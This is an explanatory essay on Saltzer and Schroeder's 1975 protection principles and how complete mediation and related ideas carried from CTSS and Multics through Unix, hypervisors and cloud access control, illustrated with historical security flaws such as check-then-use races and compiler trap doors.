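# How Saltzer and Schroeder's protection principles have lasted from time-sharing to cloud, mobile, browsers and AI agents

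## The eight principles and the time-sharing systems they came from

Protection is the part of computer security that controls which people and programs can access which stored information. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and much of what they knew came from Multics, a time-sharing system, which many people could use at once from separate terminals. The principles do not mention any particular machine or programming language. Computer security teachers still teach all eight, although computers have changed greatly since 1975.

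### Many users on one machine

A computer in the early 1960s cost millions of dollars, and most programmers never touched one. They handed in a deck of punched cards, which the computing centre ran in a batch with other people's, and a single typing mistake could waste several hours of waiting. In his 1991 Turing Award lecture, *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, Fernando Corbató likened this to leaving clothes at a laundromat. He had led the MIT group that built an alternative, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which was demonstrated in November 1961 and came into wide use in 1963. A program called the supervisor stayed in main memory and gave each user's program a brief turn on the processor, so that everyone at a terminal seemed to have the machine to themselves.

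Time-sharing created a problem that batch users had rarely faced: several people's programs took turns on one processor and in one memory, so a faulty program could overwrite another. CTSS needed a modified processor with registers that limited the memory a program could touch, and only the supervisor could set them. CTSS users also kept their programs and data permanently on the system's disks, and they wanted to share some files and keep others private. Locking strangers out of the building did little to protect the private files because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, the "intruder" on such a system may be one of its legitimate users.

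Saltzer came to the subject in 1963 as a graduate student of Corbató's, when he and a colleague, Max Smith, went looking for security holes in CTSS. They soon found quite a few. In his acceptance speech, *2010 National Computer System Security Award*, Saltzer (2010) attributed some to programming errors and more to system programmers who had not yet absorbed the idea that users needed protection from one another.

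The best-known CTSS failure was an accident. One afternoon, everyone who logged in received the complete file of user passwords instead of the message of the day. Corbató traced this to an exception he had made for the system programmers. At first only one person at a time could work in the directory that held the system's own files. The programmers, by then about a dozen, found this a bottleneck and persuaded him to let more than one of them work there at once. But the text editor had been designed for one user per directory and gave its temporary file the same name every time. When one person edited the password file while another edited the message of the day, the temporary files were swapped. The leak lasted 15 or 20 minutes before a user telephoned, and the staff spent the next twelve hours changing every password. Morris (1979), who was using CTSS at the time, thought it perhaps the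 most memorable of many such lapses on the early remote-access systems.

MIT, Bell Telephone Laboratories and General Electric began working together on Multics about a year after Saltzer first probed CTSS. This time the designers meant to build security in from the start, and they gave the system an unusually rich set of protection mechanisms.

### Policy, mechanism and principle

Saltzer and Schroeder's example of an airline booking system shows how three common protection terms fit together. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flights. Each agent is a principal, meaning that he can be granted access and held accountable for how he uses it. The passenger list is an object, and the right to print it is a permission, which is a specific form of access.

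The airline's policy is that reservation agents may not print the passenger list, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. A mechanism is the hardware or software that enforces a policy, such as an access control list, which the system keeps with an object and which names the principals who may use the object and how. A principle is advice about building mechanisms, such as "refuse access unless the access control list grants it", and it still applies when the airline changes its policy or replaces its computer.

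Later writers introduced the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the policy to hold. On a time-sharing machine, this includes the processor's memory checks, the supervisor and the login program, but not a game that a user runs in his own memory. Saltzer and Schroeder had already complained in 1975 that in most operating systems, far too much system software ran without any constraint and was so mixed up with the protection code that nobody could hope to check all of it.

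### A requirement that testing cannot confirm

The argument for design principles starts from the difficulty of showing that a system is secure. A tester can check whether a payroll program produces the right payslips. A secure system, however, has to prevent all unauthorised reading or changing of information, and every act that denies the machine to people entitled to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a "negative kind of requirement". Showing that a system meets it would require anticipating every possible threat, and they thought testing with sample cases gave almost no information about whether the designers had done so.

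Ordinary use does not reveal protection failures either, because people going about their work do not try forbidden things. In *Case Studies of Protection System Failures*, informal notes for his MIT students, Saltzer (1975) described a fast processor that checked read and write permissions with one circuit for most instructions and another for a rare special case. A later repair accidentally disabled part of the second circuit. Programs still ran correctly, and nobody noticed the fault until a team hired to attack the system examined it methodically.

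By 1975, attack exercises against many different general-purpose systems had all ended with users reading information they had no right to. Systems designed with security as a main goal also had flaws. Researchers were working on methods to rule out flaws systematically, but none yet covered a large system. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore offered the principles, drawn from experience, as a substitute, claiming only that they would make flaws fewer and less serious. They wrote that the principles were not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". If a design violates one, the designer should review it carefully, and may then decide that the violation does not matter.

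### The eight principles

The first principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the protection design as simple and small as possible. Normal use will not expose an unwanted path to the data, so someone has to find it by reading the software line by line and examining the hardware. People can do that only for a small design. An inspector of the processor with two permission circuits would have had to check both.

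With fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a salary file lists the people who may read it and the manager forgets a name, that colleague soon complains and the manager corrects the list. If the file instead lists the people who may not read it, anyone the manager forgets can read everyone's salary, and nobody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder added that in a large system some objects will never get proper thought from anyone, and refusing access by default is safer for those.

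Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder considered it the main foundation of the protection system. The system must be able to identify reliably who is making each request. Designers should also be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the owner may have withdrawn permission in the meantime. Saltzer's notes for students describe a failure of this kind. A supervisor routine for deleting files first checked whether the user had authority over the named file, then deleted the file of that name. Because the name was stored in memory that the user could alter, a user with good timing could replace it with a different name after the check and before the deletion. One time-sharing system contained several dozen flaws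 of this sort.

Open design means that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. The secret should be something small and replaceable, such as a password or a key. Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons: many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, sceptical customers can check for themselves that it is good enough, and no one can realistically keep secret the design of a system that thousands of people own. In the lecture slides for their textbook, *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009), Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek shortened the rule to "Let anyone comment on the design. You need all the help you can get."

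Of the eight principles, open design was the one that some people openly opposed in 1975. People used to military security mostly accepted that a mechanism should not rely on the attacker's ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and the attacker more likely to be caught. A newspaper story that Saltzer reprinted for his students partly supports them. A 15-year-old London schoolboy discovered that a commercial time-sharing service let any user read any location in its memory. He printed out the operating system, worked out where it stored the characters that people typed at their terminals, and read the passwords of the most privileged accounts as their owners logged in. Reading the code clearly shortened his work, but the service had also left the passwords readable, and the principle tells designers to protect those.

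Separation of privilege requires two or more independent keys or approvals for an action. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. Once different people or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Saltzer described an attack that succeeded without this safeguard. A friendly team of attackers wrote a doctored version of an operating system and mailed the tape to a US Defense Department installation with an altered copy of the manufacturer's usual covering letter, and the staff installed it. An independent confirmation from the manufacturer would presumably have stopped the attack.

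Least privilege, probably the most familiar of the eight principles, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interfere with one another, so fewer need auditing after a misuse. The military rule of "need to know" is an example. At one installation, a programmer received temporary permission to modify the supervisor because that was the quickest way to solve one user's problem. He solved it, but the permission wasn't limited to the change he needed, and he also added a hidden command that reset an account to show no usage. He and his friends had free computer time for months.

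Least common mechanism means that users should share, and all depend on, as little mechanism as possible. Any shared mechanism, especially one with shared variables, may carry information from one user to another. It also has to satisfy every user, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or two. Designers should therefore put a function in a library that each user runs as their own, rather than in the supervisor, so that anyone who distrusts the function can replace it or not use it. The CTSS editor gave its temporary file the same fixed name for every user, and its programmers had not recognised that this made the file a shared mechanism.

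The last principle, psychological acceptability, requires an interface easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly. The mechanism should also match their existing idea of what they want to protect, because they will make errors if they must translate that idea into a very different notation. CTSS kept user names and passwords in one text file. Its administrator printed the file after every change and treated the printout as a list of names, which he needed to avoid duplicates, but it also contained the passwords. A student found an old copy in a wastebasket.

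### Where the rules came from

Saltzer's 1974 paper on protection in Multics contained five principles. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that four of them reappear in the 1975 paper in revised form: fail-safe defaults, open design, least privilege and psychological acceptability. The fifth, checking every access for current authority, became complete mediation. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder also added economy of mechanism, separation of privilege and least common mechanism, and gave all eight the short names that people still use.

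Most of the ideas were older than their names. The 1975 paper credits fail-safe defaults to Ted Glaser, who suggested the rule in 1965 while advising the Multics designers, and separation of privilege to the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. For open design it cites a 1964 report by Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation on secrecy in communications networks, which it counts as one of only three significant papers on encipherment to appear in the open literature since the Second World War.

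The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the nineteenth century that a military cipher should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder did not name him when they discussed the principle in 1975, probably because they chose to credit whoever first applied an idea to computer protection rather than its original inventor. Saltzer did name him in 2010, along with Glaser, Needham, Bernie Peters, Roger Schell and Gerry Popek. He said then that most of the principles were "either ancient wisdom or suggested by other people", and that he and Schroeder had collected them and given them "catchy labels".

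Saltzer said in that speech that Multics users could not work out how to operate most of its security mechanisms, so they set them to interfere as little as possible with their work. He also said the system was not secure. It had programming bugs and design mistakes, and its programmers still failed to see many consequences of their own designs. The designers had most of the principles in mind and still fell short, so Multics cannot prove that a system built on them is safe. The experience did teach them how protection fails, and nearly all the reasons given for the principles in 1975 concern such failures.

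### Two rules that fitted computers badly

Saltzer and Schroeder also described two principles from physical security, but left them off the main list because they applied only imperfectly to computers.

Under the work factor principle, designers compare the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. This effort is easy to calculate for guessing passwords. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords, which may be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. Attackers seldom defeat computer mechanisms in ways that can be calculated like this. They usually wait for a hardware fault or look for a programming error, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take.

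One of Saltzer's cases shows how far counting the possible passwords can overestimate the work an attacker needs to do. A supervisor compared a submitted password with the stored one letter by letter and stopped at the first mismatch. A user placed his guess in memory so that only its first letter was on one page and the rest was on the next, waited until the system had moved both pages out to disk, and submitted it. He then timed a read from the second page. A fast read meant that the supervisor had already fetched that page, so the first letter was right. He could then shift the password along by one position and search for the second letter. For a four-letter password, the attack needs at most 4 × 26 = 104 guesses, although there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords.

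Compromise recording means designing a system so that if someone breaks in, the owner finds out. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can reach the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet. A computer can similarly record when someone last used each file, but a break-in may leave no physical damage, and a clever intruder can alter the records to hide it. Designers in 1975 rarely relied on the method.

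### What it would mean for a principle to last

A principle can last in at least three senses. Each needs separate evidence, because a principle may have lasted in one sense but not in another.

The easiest test for a principle to pass is that experts still recommend it. In January 2024 a group of security and privacy researchers published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a critique of client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device searches it for forbidden material. According to *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a university course page, the paper bases many of its objections on the technology's conflict with several of the 1975 principles. This is good evidence that experts still respect the principles after half a century, but weaker evidence of the principles' influence, since recommending a rule takes little effort.

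A harder test is whether manufacturers routinely build the principle into ordinary products, so that customers get it without asking. In 1975 many of the most widely used commercial batch systems, including IBM's Disk Operating System for the System/370, could not keep a determined user from any of the information they held. Thirty-five years later Saltzer still thought that few systems in use offered much security. He blamed the pace of technical change, which produced new weaknesses faster than anyone could remove the old ones. A principle can pass this test even if engineers have replaced every mechanism that implemented it in 1975.

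The third test is whether real failures can be traced to a breach of the principle. Saltzer was already asking this in October 1975, when the first question he set his students about each case was which design principles, "if any", the design had violated. In hindsight the question is too easy to answer, because the eight principles are so broad that one failure can seem to breach several. The CTSS password leak, for example, can be blamed on a breach of least common mechanism, because of the shared temporary file, or of least privilege, because a dozen people could edit the system's own directory. A breach explains a failure only if following the principle would have prevented it and the designers could realistically have followed it. The file-deletion routine meets that standard, because the user could not have swapped the file name after the check if the supervisor had first copied it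 into its own memory.

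## Complete mediation: from the 1972 reference monitor to hypervisors

Three years before Saltzer and Schroeder listed complete mediation as a principle, a panel working for the US Air Force described a component that would check every access. Anderson (1972) wrote up the panel's findings in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* and called the component a reference monitor. The panel's chair, Ted Glaser, had suggested fail-safe defaults to the Multics designers.

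### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. No system on the market was secure enough, so the Air Force had to run separate machines or clear every user for the most secret information on a shared one. Anderson thought solving this problem might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 per cent.

Time-sharing supervisors had controls to protect users from each other's faulty programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explained that these controls gave some protection against accidents but almost none against a user who set out to defeat them.

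A reference monitor checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the checks can make them approve any access. The system must always invoke it, a requirement known as complete mediation. Any program that runs without its checks becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the other requirements too. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

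Anderson checked a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system against the requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the supervisor to read or write anything outside that area, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke its monitor. The supervisor itself did not qualify as a monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

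Anderson acknowledged that the reference monitor relies on the system knowing who each user is, on the building and communication lines being secure, and on the hardware working. Someone who logs in with a stolen password will pass every check that the account's owner would pass.

### One file access, step by step

Multics, as described in Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), shows what a check involves. Suppose Jones works on a project called Inventory and runs a program that reads a file of stock levels.

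1. The program requests the file by asking the supervisor to make it available in the program's memory.
2. The supervisor identifies the source of the request. It reads a label containing Jones's name and project, which the system attached to his running program after he logged in with a password. The program cannot forge this label.
3. The supervisor looks up the policy, which is the file's access control list, and searches for the first entry that matches the label. One entry might let everyone on the Inventory project read the file.
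4. It decides. The matching entry settles what Jones may do, and if no entry matches, the supervisor refuses the request.
5. It enforces the decision by writing a descriptor, a protected record of where the file is in memory and which operations are allowed. The processor then checks every instruction that touches the file against the descriptor. If the program tries to change a stock level, the instruction fails.

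Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each object with a guard at its only door. The guard is useless if there is another way in, and changing the object's access control list is one. To find out whether O'Hara can read a file, they wrote, one must also ask whether he can change the file's list, and then whether he can change who may change it. The system therefore has to check edits to the list like any other access.

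### Decisions that outlive the permission

In the Multics example, the processor relies on the descriptor, which stores an earlier access decision. It never consults the access control list itself, because searching the list at every instruction would be far too slow. This causes a problem when the owner removes Jones from the list while his program is running. As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, letting Jones finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting him off at once may severely disrupt his work.

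Multics cut off a user's access as soon as he was removed from a file's access control list. Its supervisor tracked which descriptors came from each list and updated them as soon as the list changed. This followed the 1974 version of the principle, which required "current authority". The designers had also considered letting a file's owner supply a small program to decide each request, for example to allow access only at certain hours. They shelved the idea because running the program at every read would have taken too much computation, and running it only when a user first opened the file would have broken the principle, since the owner could not easily withdraw access afterwards.

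Unix normally checks a file's permissions only when a program opens the file. It then gives the program a file descriptor, a number that the program uses for later reads and writes. Unlike Multics, Unix does not update the descriptor when the owner changes the permissions. A program that opened the file while it was public can keep reading it after the owner has made it private, until the program closes the file or exits, which on a server may be months later.

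Cloud services often have the same problem with access tokens. A token is typically a signed statement that its holder may use a service until a stated time. Many services check the signature and expiry time without contacting the system that issued the token. If a token is valid for 60 minutes and an administrator revokes it at minute 5, such a service will accept it for another 55 minutes. If tokens last 5 minutes, a revoked token works for at most 5 more minutes, but clients must get new ones twelve times as often.

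The token expires, while a Unix descriptor has no time limit. But the descriptor exists on one machine, where an administrator can stop the program that holds it, whereas copies of a token may be anywhere. In both cases the system checks each access, but only to see whether the program or client once received permission. To learn whether the permission still stands, a cloud service has to ask the issuer at each request or receive revocations from it as they happen. Some identity services now send such revocations, much as the Multics supervisor updated its descriptors. Remembered decisions were already common when *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) listed complete mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive".

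### The gap between check and use

A check can also fail if the object changes afterward, even if the permission stays the same. The file-deletion routine in Saltzer's notes had this flaw, which programmers now call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

In the standard Unix example, a privileged program can write to any file on the system. Before writing to a file in a shared directory, it uses the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, to check whether the user who started it may write to that file. After the check succeeds but before the program opens the file, the user replaces the file with a link of the same name that leads to the system's password file. The program then opens that name and overwrites the passwords.

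The remedy is to combine the check and the use into a single operation on a single object. The program can temporarily give up its special privileges and open the file as the user, so that the kernel checks permission as part of opening it. The Unix descriptor it receives stays attached to that file even if someone later points the name at another one, which prevents the substitution. However, the descriptor also keeps working after the user loses permission to open the file.

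### Security kernels and virtual machines

Anderson's plan called for gathering all the access checks and related functions into a security kernel, a small core that people could verify separately from the rest of the system. It proposed exploring two designs. The first was a new operating system built around the kernel. In the second, the kernel would divide the hardware among users so that each appeared to have a whole computer and could run any operating system on it. IBM's VM/370 already created such virtual machines, though not for high security.

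The Air Force paid for several projects of the first kind, including one to reduce the security-critical part of Multics, until the Defense Department cancelled them in 1976. Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that the government then shifted its strategy from funding secure systems to evaluating commercial products. The evaluation criteria became known as the Orange Book, and their highest rating was A1.

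In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out what a processor must do to support virtual machines. They called an instruction sensitive if it can change the machine's real resources or if its result depends on them. They called an instruction privileged if the processor stops and hands control to the supervising program whenever an ordinary program tries to use it. They proved that a virtual machine monitor, the program that creates and controls the virtual machines, can be built if every sensitive instruction is also privileged. This condition amounts to complete mediation for machine instructions, because an instruction that is sensitive but not privileged can act on the real machine, or reveal its state, without the monitor being able to intervene.

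The VAX, a widely used minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation, did not meet the condition because several of its sensitive instructions were not privileged. Digital's engineers still set out to build a virtual machine monitor for it that would earn an A1 rating. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes how they wrote new software and changed the processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that control its circuits. VAX operating systems expected four levels of privilege, but the monitor needed the highest for itself, so it fitted their four levels into the remaining three. Customers could therefore run Digital's standard operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, and keep their existing applications.

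Digital intended the kernel to be of production quality but treated it as research, and cancelled it in 1990 without selling it. The main reasons were probably commercial. Few customers outside government wanted an A1 system, and US export controls limited sales abroad. Checking every change also took so long that it was hard to add features as fast as competitors did. The design had not failed a security test, and in 2012 *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko) still drew lessons from it on access control and layering.

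Another high-security project, LOCK, was installed on a couple of dozen systems in military command centres, according to Cryptosmith's *LOCK*. One of its main features was type enforcement, which bases access on both the user's identity and the program the user is running. Type enforcement later reached far more computers through Linux.

### Checks added to Linux by hand

In 2001 the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, a version of Linux with type enforcement, to the developers of the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds, who led them, did not want to commit the kernel to one kind of policy and asked for a general interface instead. The resulting interface, Linux Security Modules, became part of the standard kernel with version 2.6 in 2003. It places hooks throughout the kernel, just before the kernel uses a file, process, network socket or other internal object. Each hook calls the installed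 security module, which allows or denies the operation.

The designers placed the hooks at points where the kernel has already found the object itself. Putting all the checks where programs call the kernel would have been simpler, but at that point the kernel often has only a name, and the program could change what the name refers to after the check. SELinux also partly solves the problem of remembered decisions. When a program reads from a file it has already opened, SELinux repeats the check if the policy or the security label on the file or program has changed since the file was opened. It cannot do so for a program that has mapped the file into its own memory, because the program then reads the file with ordinary instructions and makes no call to the kernel. Multics covered that case by changing the descriptor.

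The weakness of this approach is that programmers have to put every hook in the right place. A forgotten hook, like other protection faults, does not show up in ordinary use. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger (2002) therefore searched the kernel for missing hooks automatically with CQUAL, a tool that analyses source code without running it. They had it treat each security-relevant object as "unchecked" until it passed through a hook, and report an error wherever an unchecked object could reach an operation that required a checked one.

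The search found several potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that one, in the code that lets a program lock a file, was exploitable. The kernel used the file descriptor's number to find the file, and the hook checked that file. The kernel then passed the number to another function, which looked up the file again. Between the two lookups, a second thread of the same program could make the number refer to a different file, and the kernel would lock a file that the hook had never checked. The code did contain a hook, and someone reading it could easily have missed this time-of-check gap. The analysis itself tracked only whether the kernel had checked an object, not whether it had checked for the right permission.

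### Hypervisors today

Virtual machine monitors, now usually called hypervisors, let cloud companies run different customers' systems on the same hardware. The x86 processors in most servers originally failed to meet Popek and Goldberg's condition too. For example, when an ordinary program used one x86 instruction to try to switch interrupts off, the processor ignored the attempt without alerting the monitor. VMware solved this in 1999 by rewriting such instructions as the program ran. From 2005, Intel and AMD added hardware support that made the rewriting unnecessary.

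A modern hypervisor divides the work much as Multics did. It sets which memory each virtual machine may use and records this in tables, and the processor checks every memory access against them. Similar hardware checks memory accesses by devices such as network cards. The hypervisor normally has no information about individual files inside a virtual machine, so the operating system there controls access to them. The hypervisor's permission checks also don't stop information from leaking through shared caches.

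The processor's checks are hard to bypass, but virtual machines also need disks, networks and other devices, and software on the host usually has to simulate some of them. This software handles complicated requests from a machine that may be hostile. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in its ESXi hypervisor (CVE-2025-22224). An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could use it to write outside the intended area of memory and so run code in the host process serving that machine. A second flaw disclosed that day could take the attacker from there into the hypervisor's kernel. Broadcom had information suggesting that attackers were already using both. The first flaw was of the same general kind as the file-deletion flaw Saltzer gave his students in 1975, though one case cannot show how common such flaws are.

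### Systems with no single door

A hypervisor controls one computer, but a large online service may run on thousands. When someone opens a shared document, the request may pass through a gateway, several internal services and a database, perhaps in different cities. No single component handles every access. Sending every request through one central monitor would slow the service down, and if the monitor failed, the whole service would stop. One could therefore argue that the reference monitor suits single machines but not large distributed systems.

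Anderson saw part of the difficulty in 1972. Networked computers generally accepted messages from each other on the "questionable basis" that the other machine was secure, so an attacker who took over one might compromise them all. The panel could not say how large the problem was and recommended more research.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access, but different components can do the checking. The objection is therefore right only about central monitors. In Multics, the supervisor and the processor already shared the checking. In a distributed system, each service can guard its own data, provided the data can be reached only through a service that checks. Each service also needs the identity of the user a request is for. If the database accepts anything that comes from the gateway, whoever takes over the gateway can read the whole database.

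The services must also use permissions that are recent enough, which is hard when copies of the permissions are spread around the world. Google built a system called Zanzibar to handle this for products including Drive and YouTube. In a 2019 paper on the system, Ruoming Pang and colleagues gave the example of Alice, who removes Bob from a folder and then asks Charlie to add new documents to it. A server with an old copy of the permissions could show Bob the new documents. To prevent this, Zanzibar gives each new version of a document a marker of when it was saved, and later checks must use permissions at least as recent as the marker. Bob may still be able to open the old documents for a short time.

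## What Multics protected, what Unix left out and what later returned

Multics divided the work of checking access between its supervisor and a processor built for the purpose. Programmers at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had worked on Multics began Unix in 1969. Unix ran on cheap, ordinary machines and left out most of this protection. It spread through the industry, while Multics never reached a hundred sites. Over the following decades, manufacturers restored many of the missing features one at a time.

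### Segments, rings and names

Multics divided a program's memory into segments, each with its own length and typically holding one file or one piece of code. Each segment's descriptor had separate bits to permit reading, writing and executing. A file of stock levels would have its read bit set, and perhaps its write bit, but not its execute bit, so the processor would refuse to run the file's contents as instructions.

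Rings were levels of privilege within one user's session. The core of the supervisor ran in ring 0, the most privileged, and a user's own programs normally ran in ring 4. Each segment had a record of which rings could read, write or call it. A program in ring 4 could enter ring 0 only through an approved entry point, called a gate. The first Multics machine, the GE-645, had no rings in its hardware, so the supervisor imitated them in software and had to check the arguments callers passed to it. The Honeywell 6180, which replaced it in 1973, handled both the rings and the argument checks in hardware. Rings protect a supervisor from its users, but they don't protect two programs from each other, because code in an inner ring can do everything that code in an outer one can.

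Multics access control lists used names with three parts: the person, the project, and a tag that in practice mostly distinguished work at a terminal from jobs left to run unattended. An asterisk matched anything. In Saltzer's 1974 example, the owner of a file wants everyone on the Inventory project except Smith to read it. The list needs two entries:

1. `Smith.*.*` has no access.
2. `*.Inventory.*` may read.

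Jones matches only the second entry, so he can read the file. Smith matches both, but the supervisor applies only the first match. Multics placed entries for named people ahead of entries for whole projects, so the supervisor refuses him. Saltzer admitted that this breaks the principle now called fail-safe defaults, because the first entry denies access instead of granting it.

PL/I, the language of most of the Multics code, also prevented a common programming mistake from becoming a security hole. Suppose a program reserves space for a 20-character name and someone types 200 characters. In C, the language of Unix, strings have no declared length, and a careless copy keeps writing into whatever comes next in memory. On most machines, that can include the address the program will return to when it finishes the current routine. In a buffer overflow attack, the attacker puts instructions in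 the extra characters and changes the return address to point to them. A PL/I string has a declared maximum length, so the program copies 20 characters and drops the rest.

In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. They credited PL/I and three hardware features. Data segments had no execute permission, so the processor would not run instructions an attacker had placed there. An address past the end of a segment caused a fault instead of reaching the next segment. The stack, where a program keeps its return addresses, grew towards higher addresses, so an overflow ran into unused space instead of the current return address. A programmer could still write a buffer overflow on Multics, but it took much more effort than in C.

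### The Air Force study

The designers of Multics wrote in a 1965 paper that the system "does not safeguard against sustained and intelligently conceived espionage". In the early 1970s, however, the Air Force wanted to process Secret and Top Secret information on one Multics machine in the Pentagon. It proposed a project to strengthen the system, but Honeywell at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough. Roger Schell, an Air Force major, and Paul Karger, a lieutenant, had both worked on Multics at MIT. They set out to show that it was not secure enough.

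They bought computer time like other customers and used no privileged accounts on the systems they attacked. They read the source code, which was open to any user at MIT, and tested their programs on an Air Force Multics in New York State before trying them on MIT's. One weakness was in a supervisor routine left over from a student's thesis. The routine no longer did anything, but it still mishandled its arguments, and the team used it to make the supervisor modify itself. They then installed a tool that could read any file and change any memory location, and hid their work by altering the record of when files had last changed.

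The team also copied MIT's password file. Multics stored each password in scrambled form, by squaring it as a number and discarding some of the bits. The team needed only a few hundred guesses to reverse this. At a meeting at Honeywell, they handed Tom Van Vleck, who had written the scrambling code, a slip of paper with his password on it.

Karger and Schell also tested whether an attacker could get the manufacturer to distribute a flaw. They planted a trap door, a hidden way around the checks, in the 6180 system at MIT that the developers used to prepare new versions, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. The trap door was harmless until someone changed one instruction. The team's 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. Unlike the doctored tape in Saltzer's notes, this software came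 from the manufacturer, so asking Honeywell to confirm that it had sent the software would not have exposed the trap door.

The report explained that an attacker could hide a trap door even better by altering the PL/I compiler. The altered compiler would add the trap door whenever it compiled Multics, and add the same alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. The source code of Multics and the compiler would then show no sign of the attack. Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie, later built such a compiler for an early version of Unix. He described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture and credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was the 1974 report.

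The report concluded that Multics was significantly better designed than other systems of its time but still not certifiably secure. The Air Force could use it where every user had at least a Secret clearance. To open it to users without clearances, designers would have to restructure it around a security kernel. In 1973, MIT researchers looked only for time-of-check to time-of-use flaws and found at least eight that an attacker could exploit. According to Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation*, the penetration studies showed the developers that fixing errors one by one could not guarantee that none remained.

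### A kernel that never reached customers

Honeywell, MIT, the Air Force and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, started designing the kernel. Early prototypes suggested that they could cut the supervisor's most privileged code by about half, but the system would be noticeably slower. In August 1976 the Air Force received an order to stop its computer security work. Karger and Schell attribute the order to Air Force Systems Command, while Van Vleck attributes it to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The two offices may have been part of the same chain of command, with the Secretary's office higher up. None of the kernel designs became part of the product, because the developers didn't have the resources to solve the performance problems.

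Honeywell added military classifications to Multics, giving every file a security level and every user a clearance. Multics enforced these labels regardless of what a file's owner put on its access control list. This is called mandatory access control, because the owner cannot waive it. Honeywell shipped it to all Multics customers, including those with no secrets to classify, so application developers had to make their programs work with it. Karger and Schell thought this was why the controls worked better with Multics applications than similar controls did on other systems, where they were optional and many programmers did not know they existed.

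In 1985 the US government's National Computer Security Center gave Multics a B2 rating, the third highest in the Orange Book. To reach B3, Honeywell would have had to take the functions unrelated to security out of ring 0, as the cancelled project had planned.

### What Unix kept and what it dropped

Thompson wrote the smallest time-sharing kernel he could and added to it gradually. He took the idea of nested directories from Multics, and later called it "the one thing I stole". He and Ritchie left out rings and access control lists.

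By the mid-1970s, a Unix file had nine permission bits: read, write and execute for its owner, the same three for one group of users, and the same three for everyone else. The bits were easy to read, but they could not directly express Saltzer's example of everyone on the Inventory project except Smith. An administrator would have to create a group of those people and keep it up to date. The group follows fail-safe defaults better than Saltzer's list does, because a new colleague has no access until someone adds him. But it is also more work to maintain, and some owners presumably just let everyone read the file.

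Unix also has a superuser, an account usually called root, for which the kernel skips the permission checks. On early Unix, a program that needed one special privilege, such as the ability to make backups or create accounts, got all of them. An attacker who took over a program running as root controlled the whole machine. Multics had powerful administrators too, but it put different groups of privileged operations behind separate gates, each with its own access control list, so a site could let someone use one group without the others.

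Ordinary users sometimes need root's privileges. Changing a password, for example, means altering a file that only root may write. Ritchie solved this with the set-user-ID bit, which makes a program run with its owner's privileges instead of those of the person who started it. The password program belongs to root and has this bit set, so anyone can use it to change their own password. But while it runs, it can also change anything else on the machine, so a mistake in it can be disastrous. Programmers later split many such programs so that only a small part runs as root.

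Matt Bishop catalogued flaws of this kind in the early 1980s in *Security Problems with the UNIX Operating System*. One was in su, a set-user-ID program that lets a person switch to another account by giving its password. If an early version of su could not open the password file, it made the user root, presumably so that someone could repair a damaged system. Unix limited how many files a program could have open, so an attacker could open files up to the limit and then start su. Because su inherited the open files, it could not open the password file and gave the attacker control of the machine. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, su would have refused to switch accounts when it could not check the password.

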